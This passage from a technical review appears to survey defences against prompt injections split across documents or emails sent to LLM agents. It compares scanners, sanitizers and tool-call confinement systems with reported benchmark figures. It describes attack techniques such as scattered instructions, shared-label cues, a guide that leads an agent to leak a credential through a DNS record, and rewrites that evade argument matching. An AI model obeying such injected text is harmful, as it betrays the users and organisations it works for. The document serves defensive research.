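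Harmless documents can also accumulate excess. If a long security manual produces 39 chunks that each score 0.125, the sum is 0.61 and the rule flags the manual, though no part of it looks much like an attack. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very long harmless inputs may need a different calibration. Their demonstration used chunks without overlap. Overlap would make the problem worse, because one odd phrase could raise the scores of two neighbouring chunks and pass the test meant to exclude isolated false alarms.

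### Joining suspicious chunks and scanning again

Summing scores doesn't bring the words from separate chunks together. Zhou and colleagues also suggest a two-stage scan, in which the application joins the most suspicious fragments and scans the result as one text. They don't report a test of this method.

Suppose the three pieces of the blog instruction are in three of the report's 20 chunks. The application first scans every chunk with a threshold low enough to flag a tenth of harmless chunks. If it flags all three chunks that contain pieces, it will on average also flag about two of the other 17. Joined together, the flagged chunks are about 2,400 tokens long, and the 40-token instruction makes up 1.7% of them, compared with 0.4% of the whole report. Either the second scanner needs a window long enough for the joined text, or the application has to cut each chunk to a passage of about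 100 tokens to fit a 512-token window. Cutting the chunks works only if the first scan identifies where in each chunk the suspicious words are.

The method depends on the first stage selecting every necessary piece. If it selects each piece 80% of the time, independently of the others, it selects all three pieces in about 51% of attacks. At 95% per piece, the figure is about 86%. But if the pieces are indistinguishable from harmless text, the first stage selects each only 10% of the time and all three in 0.1% of attacks. A stronger second scanner can't make up for this, because it never receives the missing pieces.

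Joining passages can also create meaning that the document doesn't have. In a harmless report, one passage might describe a past security breach and another might ask colleagues to post updates on the blog. Side by side, they could look like an instruction to announce the breach. A threshold chosen on ordinary text may therefore produce many false alarms, so the operator has to set the second threshold using harmless documents that have gone through the same selection and joining.

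The method could extend to separate tool outputs. After each supplier email arrives, the application could save the email's most suspicious passages and scan them with those from the next email. This adds one scan per email instead of one for every pair of emails. The application would have to keep the saved passages between scans, as conversation-level scanners do when they carry information from turn to turn.

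Attackers sometimes provide a substitute for the missing sequence numbers. In the attack that Lee and colleagues built, the fragments share a label, and the cue is an instruction for the agent to look for it. An application that catches the cue could search everything the agent has read for that label and scan the matching passages together, which would be a much smaller search than trying every combination. But attackers don't have to use an explicit label. The supplier email with the request to deal with anything left open has none, and only its meaning connects it to the other two emails.

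### Finding and removing the injected text

Other methods locate an instruction by examining how a language model responds to the text. *PISanitizer*, a paper from November 2025, presents a tool that cleans a long text before the main model reads it. The tool gives the text to a separate open model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and prompts it to follow any instructions in the text. The model generates a single token, and the tool removes the parts of the text that received the most attention from that token.

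Wording that makes a model more likely to obey an instruction should also attract more attention to that instruction, which leaves the attacker with a dilemma. The tool also works without determining whether the text contains an attack, so it doesn't rely on detectors that work poorly on long texts. A mistake may do less harm than a scanner's false alarm, because the application loses a passage rather than the whole document.

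According to the paper, the tool reduced attack success rates to nearly zero while the main model kept its performance on ordinary tasks. Cleaning a text of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds, compared with an estimated 0.7 seconds for 39 scans with ProtectAI v2 and 8.2 seconds per check with AgentWatcher.

PISanitizer evaluates neighbouring tokens together because the tokens of an injected instruction are often consecutive. This should make it better at finding a whole instruction, but it's less useful against words scattered among filler. The model might also need several steps to work out a split instruction, and the attention of the model's first output token may not reveal all the pieces. PISanitizer could still stop an attack by removing a cue that is explicit enough to attract attention. The supplier's sentence about a security breach would probably survive, because it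 contains no instruction to follow.

PromptLocate, a tool by Jia and colleagues, runs after a detector flags a text as containing an injection. It splits the text into segments that each make sense as a unit, finds those with injected instructions, and then looks for segments with data that belongs to those instructions. The application can remove these segments and keep the rest. PromptLocate doesn't run if the detector misses the attack, and *PISanitizer* reports that this dependence limited PromptLocate on long texts.

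The reported results for both tools are for injected prompts in one piece, so they don't show how either would handle an instruction scattered through a report. PromptLocate's segments could in principle cover several distant places, but its detector would first have to recognise the scattered instruction.

A defence that does well in its first tests may also do poorly in later ones. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences, including PISanitizer, from the same research group. They built an attack that rewrites an injected prompt in ten styles, then revises it to be subtler if the defence blocks it or more forceful if the main model ignores it. The attack got past many of the defences, and defences that did well on one kind of task often did poorly on another.

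Geng and colleagues also found that defences struggle when the attacker's aim resembles the user's task. The attack may then contain only false information, which a tool that removes instructions would leave in place. For example, if the employee asks whether any supplier has had a security breach, an email that falsely reports one can change the answer.

### Checking the action instead of the text

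An agent usually has to call a tool to carry out an instruction, however it entered the context, and that call brings the pieces together. Each of the three supplier emails may look harmless, but a call to publish a post announcing a security breach contains the attacker's whole aim. An application that checks the call doesn't have to find the pieces or work out how they fit together.

Xiong, Karanjai and colleagues apply this approach to divided attacks in *Reachability-Based Capability Confinement for LLM Agents under Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). Lee and colleagues describe these as attacks in which no single observation is enough to cause a violation, but several together are. Confining an agent's capabilities limits what it can do regardless of what it has read. Other studies of this approach have measured both how much protection it provides and how much it hinders ordinary tasks.

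The simplest form limits which tools the agent may use. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) draws up a plan from the user's objective alone and compares each tool call with that plan. Summarising the supplier emails requires reading them but not publishing a post, so the audit would flag the attempt to publish. The comparison takes microseconds and cut attack success by about 93% in the study's benchmark.

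However, at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. The benefit also depends on how readily the agent follows injections. The recorded runs came from an older agent, against which attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time. The agent in a small live trial without any defence read all 20 injections but followed none. With an agent like that, the audit would add little protection and could still obstruct ordinary work.

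A list of permitted tools can't stop misuse of a tool that the task requires. If the employee asks the assistant to write a blog post based on the emails, publishing is part of the task, and the assistant could still add the attacker's announcement. The application then has to check the contents of the tool call (its arguments) and where they came from.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that accepts an argument if trusted context supports it. A recipient's address that the user typed would pass, but one that appears only in a supplier's email would not. The system returns the reason for a refusal to the agent, which can then try a permitted alternative. These are the results on two benchmarks, with the cost measured on tasks without an attack:

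| Benchmark and model | Attack success without defence | With defence | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −2.0 points |

The loss in completed tasks depends on how narrowly the rules define a legitimate argument. Progent, a system that enforces rules on tool calls, completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks in the same study, compared with 78.4% for AGENTCAP. Its generated rules often allowed only the values it had predicted from the task, so they blocked other legitimate values. In Progent's own evaluation, as summarised in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%, while attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. An operator would have to measure the loss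 with the rules it plans to use.

CaMeL goes further and separates planning from reading. One component plans the task, and the system tracks permissions for each piece of data, so untrusted text can't direct the program. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without a defence.

The injections in AgentDojo and InjecAgent come in one piece, so none of these figures directly measures protection against a scattered instruction. Much of the protection will probably carry over, because if a check compares a call only with the user's request, the way an attacker arranged the text in the emails can't change the result.

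### Following data and combinations of actions

An attacker can also divide the harmful action itself. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public DNS record, which helps computers find a website. Both steps are routine, but the value is a server's secret credential, and the update lets outsiders read it.

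AGATE checks whether someone with authority approved a call, and separately whether the data in it may leave the system. It stores fingerprints of text that the agent has read and compares them with the contents of outgoing calls. An approval covers only the exact call that a person approved, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. A claim of approval inside a document has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues say such a system should have "decomposition invariance", meaning that under the same policy it reaches the same verdict on a harmful effect however the attacker divides the steps. They treat this as a research goal and don't claim to have achieved it. In their tests, rewriting a call's arguments got around the check because the altered text no longer matched what the agent had read. Matching text also obstructed legitimate work. In six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios,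 AGATE refused at least one call.

A system can instead prohibit dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending something outside the company. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested this with 400 attack tools. All the attacks succeeded without a defence, 80% succeeded with a partial list of prohibited combinations, and 15% succeeded with a complete list. That last 15% came from tools that the benchmark had labelled as writing data when they actually sent it out. The protection therefore depends on people listing the right combinations and classifying every tool correctly.

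*Unsafe Only in Combination* reports a lower attack success rate with a similar approach. Its system looks for combinations of untrusted text, private data and a channel to the outside, and changes a dangerous call as little as it can. Attack success fell from 27.0% to 1.2% across three benchmarks.

Some systems check the whole plan before the agent starts. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 14 business scenarios. In ten of them (71%), the request led to a plan that broke company policy, although every step passed six types of classifier. A language model that read the entire plan, combined with tracking of sensitive data, caught all ten confirmed attacks without a false alarm. But ten is a small sample, and a check that missed a quarter of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all. A plan-level check also comes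 too early to catch an instruction that the agent assembles from emails during the task, unless the application checks the plan again whenever it changes.

Research on attacks with several stages doesn't always cover scattered instructions. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) presents an auditor that reads an agent's recorded history when the agent is about to do something consequential. The study covers attacks in which at least two connected stages each contribute to the result. It explicitly excludes attacks that only split one instruction into fragments, although the auditor seems well suited to detecting them.

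Action checks also can't prevent harm that requires no unusual action. If the employee asks for a summary and the scattered text makes the assistant include a false claim, the assistant's only action is to return the summary, as requested. The same applies when the résumé causes a model to recommend an unsuitable applicant. In such cases, the application has to catch the pieces in the text or check the answer.

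An operator might therefore want to combine text scanning with action checks, but defences can interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (2026) found that one defence may rewrite a request or tool output into a form the next one rejects. A stack of four defences stopped every attack but let only 5.0% of harmless tasks succeed. A stack of two let 0.4% of attacks and 77.5% of harmless tasks succeed, and used 40% fewer tokens than the baseline.
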